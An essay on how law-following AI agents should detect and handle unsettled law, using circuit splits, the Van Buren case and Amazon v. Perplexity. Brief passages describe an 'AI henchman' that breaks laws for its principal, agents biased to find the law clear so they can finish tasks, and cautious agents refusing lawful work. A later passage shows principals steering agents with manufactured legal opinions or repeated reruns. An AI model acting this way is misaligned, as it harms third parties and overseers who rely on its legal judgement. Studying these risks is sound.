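# What a Law-Following AI Agent Should Do When the Law Is Unsettled

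## Law-following AI agents and the ways law comes to be unsettled

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as buying goods, filing forms, keeping records or running code, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal, a term from agency law, which covers people who act for others. A law-following AI agent works for its principal but refuses illegal orders and avoids illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

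That limit is easy to apply when everybody knows whether an act is legal, but often nobody does. The question may be new, courts may disagree about it, two countries may have different rules, or a legislature may have written the statute with only people in mind. A legal question is unsettled when the authoritative sources, chiefly constitutions, statutes and court decisions, leave at least two plausible answers. An answer is plausible if a competent lawyer could defend it in good faith. An agent can look up an obscure rule, but it could read every statute and judgment on an unsettled question and still find more than one plausible answer.

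### The case for agents that follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for such agents in *Law-Following AI*, a Fordham Law Review article. They consider AI systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer as well as a human expert, and concede that this definition is too demanding for legislation. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) define an agent as any system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. The broader definition is more useful for unsettled law, because a mediocre agent filing a tax return can encounter the same unclear tax rule as an expert one.

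O'Keefe and colleagues describe a loyal agent as one that acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. They call a loyal agent with no legal limits an "AI henchman", which will break the law whenever doing so serves the principal. A competent henchman may not do so often, because detection and liability would hurt the principal too. But it treats the law as a set of risks, and an unclear statute simply lowers the odds of a penalty. A law-following agent needs some view of what the law requires, which an unclear statute doesn't supply.

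O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and don't insist on obedience to every law. They think the case for law-following is strongest where agents exercise government power. They are also open to an agent that sometimes does things it judges may be illegal, and they leave the question of how much legal risk it should run to later research.

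Law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) admit in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that telling an AI to follow the law is at present a bit like telling a cow to. They want legislatures to make agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe an approach that needs no new statute, in which developers design the agent to comply with the rules that would apply if it were human, whether or not those rules do apply to it.

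Developers already give their AI systems ethical constraints of their own choosing. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator, which Google had tuned to give more diverse results, drew "1943 German soldiers" as racially diverse, and critics concluded that the company was building its politics into its products. O'Keefe and colleagues think that some faction will always object, with reason, when a company picks the values. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, name four advantages of law over morality as a source of constraints. Law has more legitimacy because elected legislatures enact it, it comes from a short list of recognised sources, which ethics lacks, its prohibitions are usually more precise than moral ones, and it has procedures that end disputes about its meaning.

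The comparison is persuasive. Two lawyers who disagree about a statute at least agree on which text to read and whose ruling would settle the dispute, while two moral philosophers may agree on neither. But the legal system takes time to settle disputes, and an agent that has to decide this afternoon whether to act may be facing a question that a court won't answer for three years. The article itself quotes a caution from Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety that applying a written law always requires interpretation, and that the law keeps its legitimacy only if the interpreter is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism, which an AI agent is not.

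The point is more pressing for current AI systems than for older proposals for law-abiding machines. In those proposals, programmers translated a handful of rules into code before release, so they had time to interpret them. Current systems can read statutes written in ordinary language with some reliability, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues consider broad law-following feasible, but it also means that the agent interprets the law in the middle of a task.

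### How law gets its answers

The United States serves as the example here, because most of the argument about law-following agents concerns American law.

A legislature enacts a statute in general words. Somebody then does something that the words may or may not cover, somebody else sues or prosecutes, and a court decides how the words apply to those facts. Its decision becomes precedent, so certain other courts, depending on their place in the hierarchy, must decide the same question the same way. In the federal system, district courts hold trials, thirteen courts of appeals sit above them, and the Supreme Court sits at the top. Twelve of the courts of appeals each cover a region called a circuit, and the thirteenth takes particular subjects such as patents. The states have their own courts for state law.

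A Supreme Court ruling on federal law binds every court in the country. A published decision of a court of appeals binds the district courts in its own circuit, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) explains, and it generally binds later three-judge panels of the same court. It does not bind the other circuits. It remains binding until the Supreme Court or a larger group of judges on the same court overrules it, or Congress changes the statute. A district judge's ruling decides the case at hand and binds no other judge.

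The Supreme Court chooses nearly all of the cases it hears, and it hears few. In its 2024 Term it received 3,856 filings and decided 68 argued cases. The twelve regional courts of appeals published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year. On most questions of federal law, then, the final answer, if there is one, comes from a regional court of appeals.

Courts also rule late, because they wait for somebody to bring a dispute, normally after the act. Blycha and colleagues complain that this is far too slow for software that acts in seconds. Legislators sometimes leave wording open on purpose, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives two reasons. Members who disagree can each vote for the meaning they prefer, and an open standard can adapt to circumstances that nobody foresaw. People have to work out later what the words cover, and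 AI agents now have to do part of that work.

### Four sources of doubt

Some legal questions are unsettled because they are new. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026, after a series of alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If a developer elsewhere tells an agent to set up a similar test, the agent can find California's complaint, but it gives only one side's view of the law. Until a court rules, the agent has only generally worded laws and arguments by analogy to rely on.

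Law can also be unsettled because courts disagree. In a circuit split, two or more federal courts of appeals reach different conclusions on the same question of federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026) describes one about immigration detention. A federal statute requires the government to hold certain people without bond while it seeks to remove them, including an "alien seeking admission". The Fifth and Eighth Circuits apply those words to anyone present in the country without lawful admission. By the end of July 2026, six other circuits had limited them to people actively seeking admission. An AI agent preparing detention decisions for the federal government would therefore have to treat a man in Texas as ineligible for bond, but the same man in California, on the same facts, as eligible to request it.

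Binding precedent covers each of those two decisions, so neither is doubtful in itself. The law is in doubt for people in circuits that have not ruled, and for anyone whose single act touches several circuits. The Congressional Research Service listed 97 splits that arose or widened in 2025 and were still open in July 2026, 28 of them in criminal law and procedure. The list covers only decisions on topics of interest to Congress in which the court acknowledged the disagreement, so the true number is presumably higher. Splits can last for years, because each circuit follows its own first decision and the Supreme Court steps in only when it thinks the matter important enough.

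Countries disagree too, and no court sits above them all to settle their disagreements. An agent may run on a server in one country for a user in a second and affect somebody in a third. Kolt and colleagues note that the governing law could be that of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, or where the people it affects are. They add that it is unclear whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. Even after someone has chosen, the laws may conflict. For example, a US court might order a company to hand over customers' emails from its European office while European data-protection law restricts sending them. The company's agent could then face two clear rules with no agreed way to rank them.

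The last source of doubt is a statute whose drafters never thought of AI. Fraud, for instance, generally requires somebody who knew that a statement was false. If an agent with contrary evidence in its files writes a false claim into an advertisement, and its principal never sees the text, it is unclear whether anybody committed fraud, because lawyers disagree about whether or how to attribute a mental state to software. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, over an AI shopping agent's use of Amazon's site, raises a similar difficulty about the federal statute on unauthorised access to computers. Recent California and New York statutes on advanced AI take a small step by including, among the risks they address, conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. Those are easy cases, since hardly anyone doubts that an agent should refuse to extort money.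 Comparing the model with a human helps much less when the limits of an offence are unclear for humans as well.

### Why the question is harder for an agent

People deal with unclear law all the time, mostly without a theory. Three things help them, and an agent either lacks these or has them in a weaker form.

If a thousand accountants decide separately whether to claim a doubtful deduction, some will and some won't, and the resulting disputes give courts a variety of cases to decide, but a thousand copies of one agent will probably all do the same thing. The workshop *Proceedings* stress that anyone who builds a method of interpretation into such agents must be comfortable with it being applied automatically and on a large scale. They also mention research on European privacy law suggesting that comprehensive automated monitoring could give force to rules that authorities rarely enforce,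 even where legislators never meant them to apply so strictly. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that a single trial judge's ruling could change the conduct of every law-following agent at once. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of trial judges drawn at random from around the country.

People can also ask a lawyer, and they do when much is at stake. An agent could too, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to in hard cases. But it cannot ask a lawyer about every legal question, because the delay would remove much of the reason for using an agent. So it will answer many seemingly minor questions of uncertain law on its own, including some that turn out to be important.

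A person unsure whether something is a crime hesitates partly because she might go to prison, and she hesitates more as the penalty and the doubt grow. Courts and legislators rely on this. An AI agent doesn't face prison or the loss of its reputation, so any caution it shows comes from its developers. The principal's own liability makes up some of the difference, and several participants at the workshop thought it could be enough for private companies. Few thought it would be enough for governments, where immunity rules block many lawsuits. A wrong reading of the law can also harm someone who is neither agent nor principal, such as the man in detention or the customer who believed the advertisement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that computer scientists have given little thought to these third parties, who are central to the law of agency.

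### Four policies

O'Keefe and colleagues include the question of how an agent should decide under legal uncertainty in their research agenda, but they do not answer it. Most of the answers people give fall under four policies.

Under the cautious-reading policy, the agent treats an act as forbidden if any plausible reading of the law forbids it. Under the prediction policy, it estimates how the competent court would most likely rule and acts on that estimate. Under the escalation policy, it holds off on the doubtful act and asks a human. Under the principal's-choice policy, it acts on whichever plausible reading the principal picks, but refuses to act on a reading that no competent lawyer could defend.

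The policies require different skills. A cautious agent only has to find the plausible readings of the law, while a predicting agent must also rank them and know which court's view counts. Escalation and principal's choice both leave the decision to a human, but an escalated question may go to someone other than the principal, such as a lawyer whose job is to refuse permission. All four policies depend on the agent noticing that a question has more than one plausible answer.

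## How an agent can tell that a legal question is unsettled

A clever lawyer can raise some doubt about almost any legal question, so an agent can't treat every doubt alike. It needs a test it can run before it acts, and there are five obvious candidates. An agent could call a question unsettled when courts have ruled on it differently, when no court with binding authority has ruled on it, when competent readers disagree about it, when the estimated chance of a particular ruling is in a middle range, such as 20 to 80 percent, or when the law itself contains no answer.

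Legal philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about whether the law has gaps, meaning questions it doesn't answer. This makes it hard for an agent to tell that a question is unsettled by asking whether the law contains an answer, though that seems like the most direct test.

### Law that is hard to find and law that has no answer

Some legal questions have answers that are just hard to find. A town's rule on keeping bees may sit in a scanned document that no search engine has indexed, but a clerk could read it out. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described questions that existing rules don't settle. Suppose a rule forbids vehicles in a park. It covers cars, but does it cover a child's electric toy car? The people who made the rule never considered the toy, and the ordinary use of "vehicle" doesn't decide the matter, so searching won't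 turn up an answer. Hart called this feature of general words their open texture. He thought that a judge in such a case has discretion, and that her ruling makes a little new law.

Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, defines more exact terms. A case is determinate if only one result is consistent with the legal materials, indeterminate if every imaginable result is, and underdeterminate if more than one result is but not all are. The toy car case is underdeterminate, since a judge could fine the parents or let them off but couldn't jail the child. Most of the doubtful questions an agent meets will presumably be underdeterminate too. For example, an agent may be unsure whether a tax deduction is allowed but still know that it mustn't invent the receipts.

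Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, argued against Hart that hard cases have right answers, even when nobody can prove them to everyone's satisfaction. One of his favorite examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. In Dworkin's view, such moral principles are part of the law, so a judge who has run out of rules still has law to apply. He thought the right answer is the one that follows from the principles that best fit and justify the rest of the legal system.

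The US Supreme Court divided over a similar point in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when it told courts to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued that Congress's instructions sometimes "run out" and leave a choice of policy. The majority replied that every statute has a "single, best meaning". According to Showalter (2025), Kagan had written in 2019 that the law has no answer when a text has more than one "reasonable construction". If she is right, testing whether the law has an answer and testing whether competent readers can disagree will usually identify the same cases as unsettled.

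Most legal scholars agree with Kagan that the law sometimes runs out. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively defends the opposing view that US law directs the judge to an outcome in all or nearly all cases. He considers the usual reasons for doubting this, including vagueness, ambiguity, silence and contradiction, and concludes that none of them leaves the judge without law. For example, he holds that a vague word can have an exact boundary even though nobody knows exactly where it lies. Unlike Dworkin, he accepts that law is a social practice, and his argument doesn't need moral principles to be part of the law. Capps thinks that legal rules guide a competent judge to the outcome, which requires more than the existence of a correct answer. A rule telling a judge to guess which number a machine had picked at random would have a correct answer but give her no way to reach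 it.

An agent can't use the test, whether Capps or Hart is right. If Capps is right, the test would almost never flag a question as unsettled, even one that divides courts for decades. If Hart is right, the agent would have to judge whether a case lies at the fringe of a rule's words, and that fringe has no clear boundary. Either way, the agent's problem is that it has to act without knowing how a court would rule. Kolt and colleagues decline to choose between Hart and Dworkin in their work on aligning AI with law, and an agent deciding whether a question is open doesn't need to choose between them either.

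The philosophical dispute matters more after the agent has noticed the doubt. More searching will resolve the bee question. With the toy car, Hart's view implies that even an excellent lawyer can only predict the ruling, while on Dworkin's or Capps's view careful legal reasoning might still find the answer. The possibility of finding an answer would be a reason to let a capable agent keep working on the question before it gives up.

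### Four tests that an agent could run

The easiest way to tell that a legal question is unsettled is to check whether courts disagree about it, because rulings are public and judges often say so when they depart from another court. But this test misses new questions, because at least two courts must rule before they can disagree. It also gives false alarms, since a split creates little doubt where the local court of appeals has already ruled.

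If an agent treats a question as unsettled whenever no binding court has ruled on it, it will flag new questions but also nearly everything else, including whether a company may buy printer paper. To avoid stopping over such routine acts, the agent has to count an act as settled when a statute plainly covers it or earlier cases plainly extend to it, which requires judging what is plain. *Clarity Doctrines* (Re, 2019) finds the same difficulty in legal rules that depend on whether the law is "clear". Courts that want an objective standard tend to demand a case exactly on point. But every new situation differs somehow from earlier ones, so a court that insisted on perfect certainty would in effect repeal the law. Re points out that precedent can make an answer certain without such a case.

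The test of whether competent readers disagree comes closest to the definition of an unsettled question. But lawyers are paid to defend positions, and nearly every appeal has a lawyer on each side, so the agent should look for disagreement among people neither side is paying, such as scholars and judges. It could also put the question to several AI models and see whether their answers differ, much as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* did with written rules. Even sincere disagreement can continue after a question is settled. After a 5–4 Supreme Court decision, for example, four very competent readers still think the answer is wrong.

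With an estimated probability, a developer can widen the band for cases where a mistake would do more harm. A 10 percent chance that an act is a felony falls outside the 20 to 80 band, but most people would want to know about it. Some judges already think in percentages, but they disagree on the cut-off for calling a statute clear. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals-court judge, wrote in a 2016 book review that his was about 65–35, while some colleagues seemed to want 90–10 and others accepted 55–45. Re objects that the meaning of such figures is unclear. A figure of 80 percent could describe the balance of the arguments, the odds that a reader would keep her view if she had perfect information, or the share of qualified readers who would agree.

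That objection is weaker for an agent, which can estimate the chance that a particular court will adopt a particular reading. Those estimates can be checked against later rulings, and researchers have begun to measure whether AI models' confidence about law is reliable. A bigger problem is that a lawyer may still be able to defend an unlikely reading in good faith, so an agent using the band would ignore some readings that the cautious-reading policy has to count.

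### A worked example: "exceeds authorized access"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal statute against hacking. Under the statute, it is a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Since 1986 the statute has defined the second phrase as using authorised access to get or change information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". For decades it was unclear whether this covered people who were allowed to open a file but did so for a forbidden reason.

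Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction. By the time the Supreme Court heard his case in November 2020, the courts of appeals were evenly divided. Between 2001 and 2010, the First, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had taken the view that misusing one's access could be a crime. The Ninth and Fourth Circuits rejected that view in 2012, the Second in 2015 and the Sixth in 2020. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to him, such as particular files or databases.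 Van Buren was allowed into the database, so he had not violated the CFAA.

When an agent would have detected the doubt depends on which test it used. Competent readers disagreed by 2003 at the latest, when the law professor Orin Kerr published an article arguing that breaching contractual limits on computer use shouldn't count as a crime of unauthorised access. An agent watching for a conflict between appeals courts on this phrase would have found none until 2012. An agent relying on a probability estimate might have missed the doubt too. At the start of 2011 it would have found four appeals courts adopting the broad reading and none squarely against them on the phrase, and it could reasonably have put that reading's chances above 80 percent.

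An agent that asked whether a binding court had ruled would have gotten different answers in different places. In Georgia, the Eleventh Circuit settled the question in 2010 when it upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had looked up people's records for personal reasons. For the next decade, an agent there would have treated such searches as plainly criminal and refused to run them, based on a reading that the Supreme Court later rejected. That mistake was at least on the safe side, but the agent could have done better by also watching for signs that precedent might change. Once the Supreme Court agreed in April 2020 to hear Van Buren's case, an agent in Georgia had good reason to doubt the local rule.

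Testing whether the law contains an answer would never have identified the question as unsettled, because all nine justices found an answer in the statute, though they disagreed about what it was. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, found that the statute's text, context and structure supported Van Buren. She therefore saw no need for the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve remaining doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the dissenters, thought the statute's ordinary meaning supported the government.

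In a footnote to *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court left open whether only technical barriers put information off-limits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's phrase "exceeds authorized access," or whether contracts and written policies can too. An agent that recorded the phrase as settled in June 2021 would be right about Van Buren's conduct but wrong about a website whose terms of use forbid certain visitors. An agent therefore has to run its tests on the specific act it is considering rather than rely on a label attached to the statute.

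An agent can also easily mistake a settled question for an unsettled one. Lawyers wrote a great deal about the split before 2021, and a model trained on that writing might still report it as unresolved. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to use search tools to keep up with statutes and rulings, and that would be enough here because a single Supreme Court decision resolved the split.

### People are bad judges of clarity

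Any test that relies on somebody's sense of whether a text is clear can also be biased by the outcome that person prefers. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, gave nearly 1,000 law students statutes with disputed meanings. Some students said whether they themselves found the text ambiguous, and others said whether ordinary readers would. Among students judging for themselves, those with strong views about who ought to win were much less likely to call the text ambiguous. The answers of students judging for ordinary readers depended much less on their preferences.

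Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani then tested whether the same thing happens when people choose between readings. In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), they surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester, using facts from real Supreme Court cases. Each student said which side ought to win as a matter of policy and, setting that preference aside, which side's reading was better. The researchers worded the second question differently for different students.

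In one case, a man had sold pornographic videos without knowing that a performer was a minor, and the parties disputed whether the statute required him to know. Of the students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85 percent thought its reading fitted the ordinary meaning better or probably did, compared with 11 percent of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When students were asked which reading ordinary readers would prefer, the figures were 37 and 40 percent. Across all four cases in the main analysis, each one-step increase in preference for the government on a four-point scale was associated with a shift towards its reading of about 0.53 steps in a student's own interpretation and 0.21 steps in the interpretation she expected from ordinary people.

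In two of the cases the students also predicted what a court would do, and they tended to predict the outcome they wanted. Farnsworth and colleagues count this as another failure to separate preference from judgement, though in their regressions the students' preferences affected these predictions less than half as strongly as they affected their own readings. An agent that forecasts rulings could therefore be biased too, but perhaps less than one that asks itself what the law means.

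Judges and AI agents may differ from law students, but Farnsworth and colleagues doubt that experience solves the problem, since in earlier surveys students at the end of their first year did no better than beginners. An AI agent may have no view about drug dealers or their sentences, but it has a task to finish, and its training may have rewarded finishing tasks. If that has a similar effect, an agent would tend to find the law clear whenever a clear answer lets it proceed.

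The experiments suggest a simple precaution. The agent should ask whether independent lawyers in the relevant jurisdiction would disagree, and give less weight to whether the text seems clear to it. According to the 2011 paper, nobody could check whether the students were right about ordinary readers, because any real readers used for comparison would have preferences of their own. An agent's developer is in a better position because it can compare the agent's answers with those of a panel of real lawyers.

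### The two errors, and doubt made to order

An agent may mistake settled law for unsettled law, or the reverse, and the harm from each error depends on its policy. If an agent on the cautious-reading policy wrongly sees doubt, it refuses something lawful, which is annoying and sometimes harmful. The same mistake is worse for an agent that lets its principal choose among readings, because it offers the principal a permission that the law doesn't give. Missing real doubt is bad under any policy, since the agent then acts on one reading without its policy's safeguard.

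So not every agent should use the same test for whether a question is unsettled. In *How Clear is “Clear”?*, Doerfler (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about courts. Critics such as Judge Frank Easterbrook complain that "there is no metric for clarity", and Doerfler replies that calling a text clear means only that it is clear enough for the purpose at hand. The required degree of clarity should then vary with the consequences of finding the text clear. This suggests that an agent should need little doubt to treat a question as unsettled under the cautious policy, and more under principal's choice.

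Doerfler also separates rules for finding out what a statute means from rules for deciding a case when its meaning stays uncertain. The four policies belong with the rules for deciding. He argues that courts should nearly always finish looking at the evidence before they declare a text unclear. An agent should do the same, because otherwise it might stop work over a vague phrase that an easily found regulation defines.

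People who want a particular result can also manufacture doubt. In August 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in a memo that physical pain counted as torture under the federal ban only if it matched the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death. The office took that standard partly from statutes about health benefits, and it withdrew the memo in 2004. Until then, an agent that took any opinion from qualified lawyers as evidence of doubt would have considered the ban much less settled than it was.

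Legal opinions supporting a particular reading used to take skilled people weeks to write, but an AI model can now draft one for almost any reading in minutes. A principal could publish a dozen and let its agent find them. It could also run the agent repeatedly until one run reported doubt, or describe the facts so oddly that no precedent seemed to fit. These tactics would help a principal most if its agent lets the principal choose among readings. Outsiders could also exploit a cautious agent, for example by publishing an argument that a competitor's product is illegal so that the competitor's agents stop selling it.

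Changing the threshold won't solve this. Doerfler grants that a judge who wants a particular result can exaggerate how clear a text is, but notes that she can just as easily call an unlikely reading "more likely than not". Restrictions on the evidence look more promising. An agent could discount opinions that an interested party commissioned or that appeared after the task began. Its developer could also have a separate system judge whether the question is open, without telling that system which answer the principal wants. That system could still be wrong, but it would be harder for the principal to steer.

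## Laws written for people, applied to what AI agents do

When a statute's words assume a human actor, there is real doubt about how it applies to an AI agent. Many criminal statutes begin with "whoever" or "any person". The CFAA punishes someone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, wiretap laws give a "party" to a conversation freedoms that an outsider lacks, and fraud generally requires somebody who acted knowingly. If a clerk logs in to a website, records a phone call or writes a false advertisement, it is usually clear who did it, but if an AI agent does, the law could hold the user responsible, or the company that runs the model, or nobody.

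### Whether an agent can break the law at all

If the law doesn't bind an AI agent, nothing the agent does is illegal, so an instruction to avoid illegal acts rules out nothing. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the law-grounding problem and compares two solutions: giving agents real legal duties, or testing whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law.

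O'Keefe grants that the human comparison has some appeal. It is probably what people mean when they say an AI system infringed a copyright. Lawyers already reason this way about immunity. The King of England may be immune from prosecution, but they can still ask whether his act would have been a crime without the immunity.

He prefers real duties for agents, mainly because they may soon act in ways that no human could. An agent might copy itself, hand parts of a job to the copies, talk to hundreds of people at once and then erase its own memory. Jurors would have little basis for deciding whether a human who did all that would have broken the law. The comparison with a human also fails for rules that apply only to AI. If a legislature required AI agents to announce themselves on websites, no human could break that rule, so under the comparison no agent could either. The rule that makes employers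 pay for their employees' civil wrongs applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, which an agent without duties can't do.

These are good reasons for a legislature to act, but an agent working today needs a test that doesn't depend on new legislation. Besides the human comparison, it could ask whether its act would make an actual person, such as its user or developer, a lawbreaker. This test doesn't require pretending that the agent is a person, but it would permit a false advertisement if no human knew that the claim was false. The choice between the tests hardly matters for extortion or theft, but it does matter for an agent that shops on a website whose owner doesn't want it there.

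### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. The browser's built-in agent, the Assistant, can find and buy products inside a user's Amazon account. It sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of the site, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Cooley.

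Amazon's complaint against Perplexity, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. In a cease-and-desist letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of intentionally hiding the agent's identity. Amazon sued on November 4 under the CFAA and California's similar statute.

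Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's social-media accounts in one place, and Facebook users gave it permission to use their accounts. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop and tried to block it, but the company carried on. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had expressly withdrawn its own.

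On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco relied on *Power Ventures* in granting Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order for which a plaintiff normally has to show that it is likely to win. Courthouse News quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. At the hearing, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, she called herself "kind of stuck" with a very broad statute and said that people ought to be allowed to use such shopping assistants. She delayed the order for seven days, and the Ninth Circuit suspended it while considering Perplexity's appeal.

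The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction on August 4. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a panel of three, didn't need to decide whether Amazon's objection outweighed the user's permission, because he concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the panel took to mean a person, and it called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The remaining question was whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The panel defined access as entering a computer system, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* shows that the answer depended heavily on the route the messages took. Perplexity's servers communicate only with the user's computer, which communicates with Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems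 had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. The panel therefore held that the user had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. It also invoked the rule of lenity, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes, partly because Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

The panel limited its holding to access under the hacking statutes on the facts in the record, and wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Amazon could still bring claims in contract or tort and, according to a footnote, regulate its users through its terms of service. A court might still find that a developer had accessed a website if the developer exercised more control over its agent, or if its servers communicated directly with the website's. The panel also only predicted who would win, since the case hadn't gone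 to trial.

The law professor Orin Kerr had proposed a different approach in June. Kerr (2026) argues in *AI Agents and the CFAA* that someone who is given a user's password is authorised if, and only if, he acts as the user's agent. Kerr compares this with a business owner who gives an employee the key to his house so that she can feed the pets. Whether she is trespassing depends on whether he permitted that entry. So Kerr would ask whom the Assistant was working for, while the panel asked whose machine contacted Amazon. Perplexity might win on either question. But if an agent ran entirely on its developer's servers and did only what the user asked, Kerr's test would presumably protect it, and the panel's reasoning might not.

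Most commentators welcomed the outcome. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called it right both legally and technically. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called Judge Chesney's decision "shockingly poor" and thought the new opinion replaced bad precedent with better. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's post, was more troubled. He pointed out that courts will now have to examine exactly what each provider does to help its users, and that a provider becomes the responsible party if it crosses a line that is still unclear. He also asked what risks users face now that they are the ones accessing Amazon.

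Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a November 20 hearing, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1 she had dismissed some of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against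 Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

### What a careful agent should have believed at each date

Suppose a user in California asks an agent built like the Assistant to buy a kettle on Amazon. In the summer of 2025, before the barrier went up, the agent would have found terms of service that forbade the purchase but no ruling on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The question was unsettled, and because *Van Buren* had left open what effect written policies have, the terms alone were weak evidence of a crime.

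After the barrier and the letter, the facts looked much more like those in *Power Ventures*, which binds trial courts in California. A careful agent should then have thought Amazon somewhat more likely than not to win. It should also have noticed that, unlike Power Ventures' systems, the Assistant works through the user's own computer. Some lawyers thought Amazon's claims would fail anyway. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argued that, after *Van Buren*, the CFAA doesn't cover violations that amount to breaches of contract.

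The March injunction was an order to Perplexity, so the Assistant would have had to obey it once it took effect, whatever anyone thought of the statute. For other companies' agents, it was one trial judge's reluctant opinion, and it should have raised their estimate of Amazon's chances a little. The Ninth Circuit's decision to suspend the order should have lowered that estimate again, because an appeals court weighs who is likely to win before it grants a suspension. *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* (Riley, 2026) reported another hint from the June 11 oral argument, where one of the judges worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the order.

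After August 4, an agent in the nine western states could treat the developer's liability under the CFAA as mostly settled, provided that its messages reached Amazon through the user's computer. Elsewhere the ruling was persuasive but not binding. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider the question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). An agent that refused to buy the kettle in November and agreed in August would have been consistent, because the evidence had changed. By December, an agent would also have needed to know whether it was running on a phone. The December decision means only that Amazon's iPhone claims are worth litigating, but an agent on an iPhone can't assume that the August ruling covers it.

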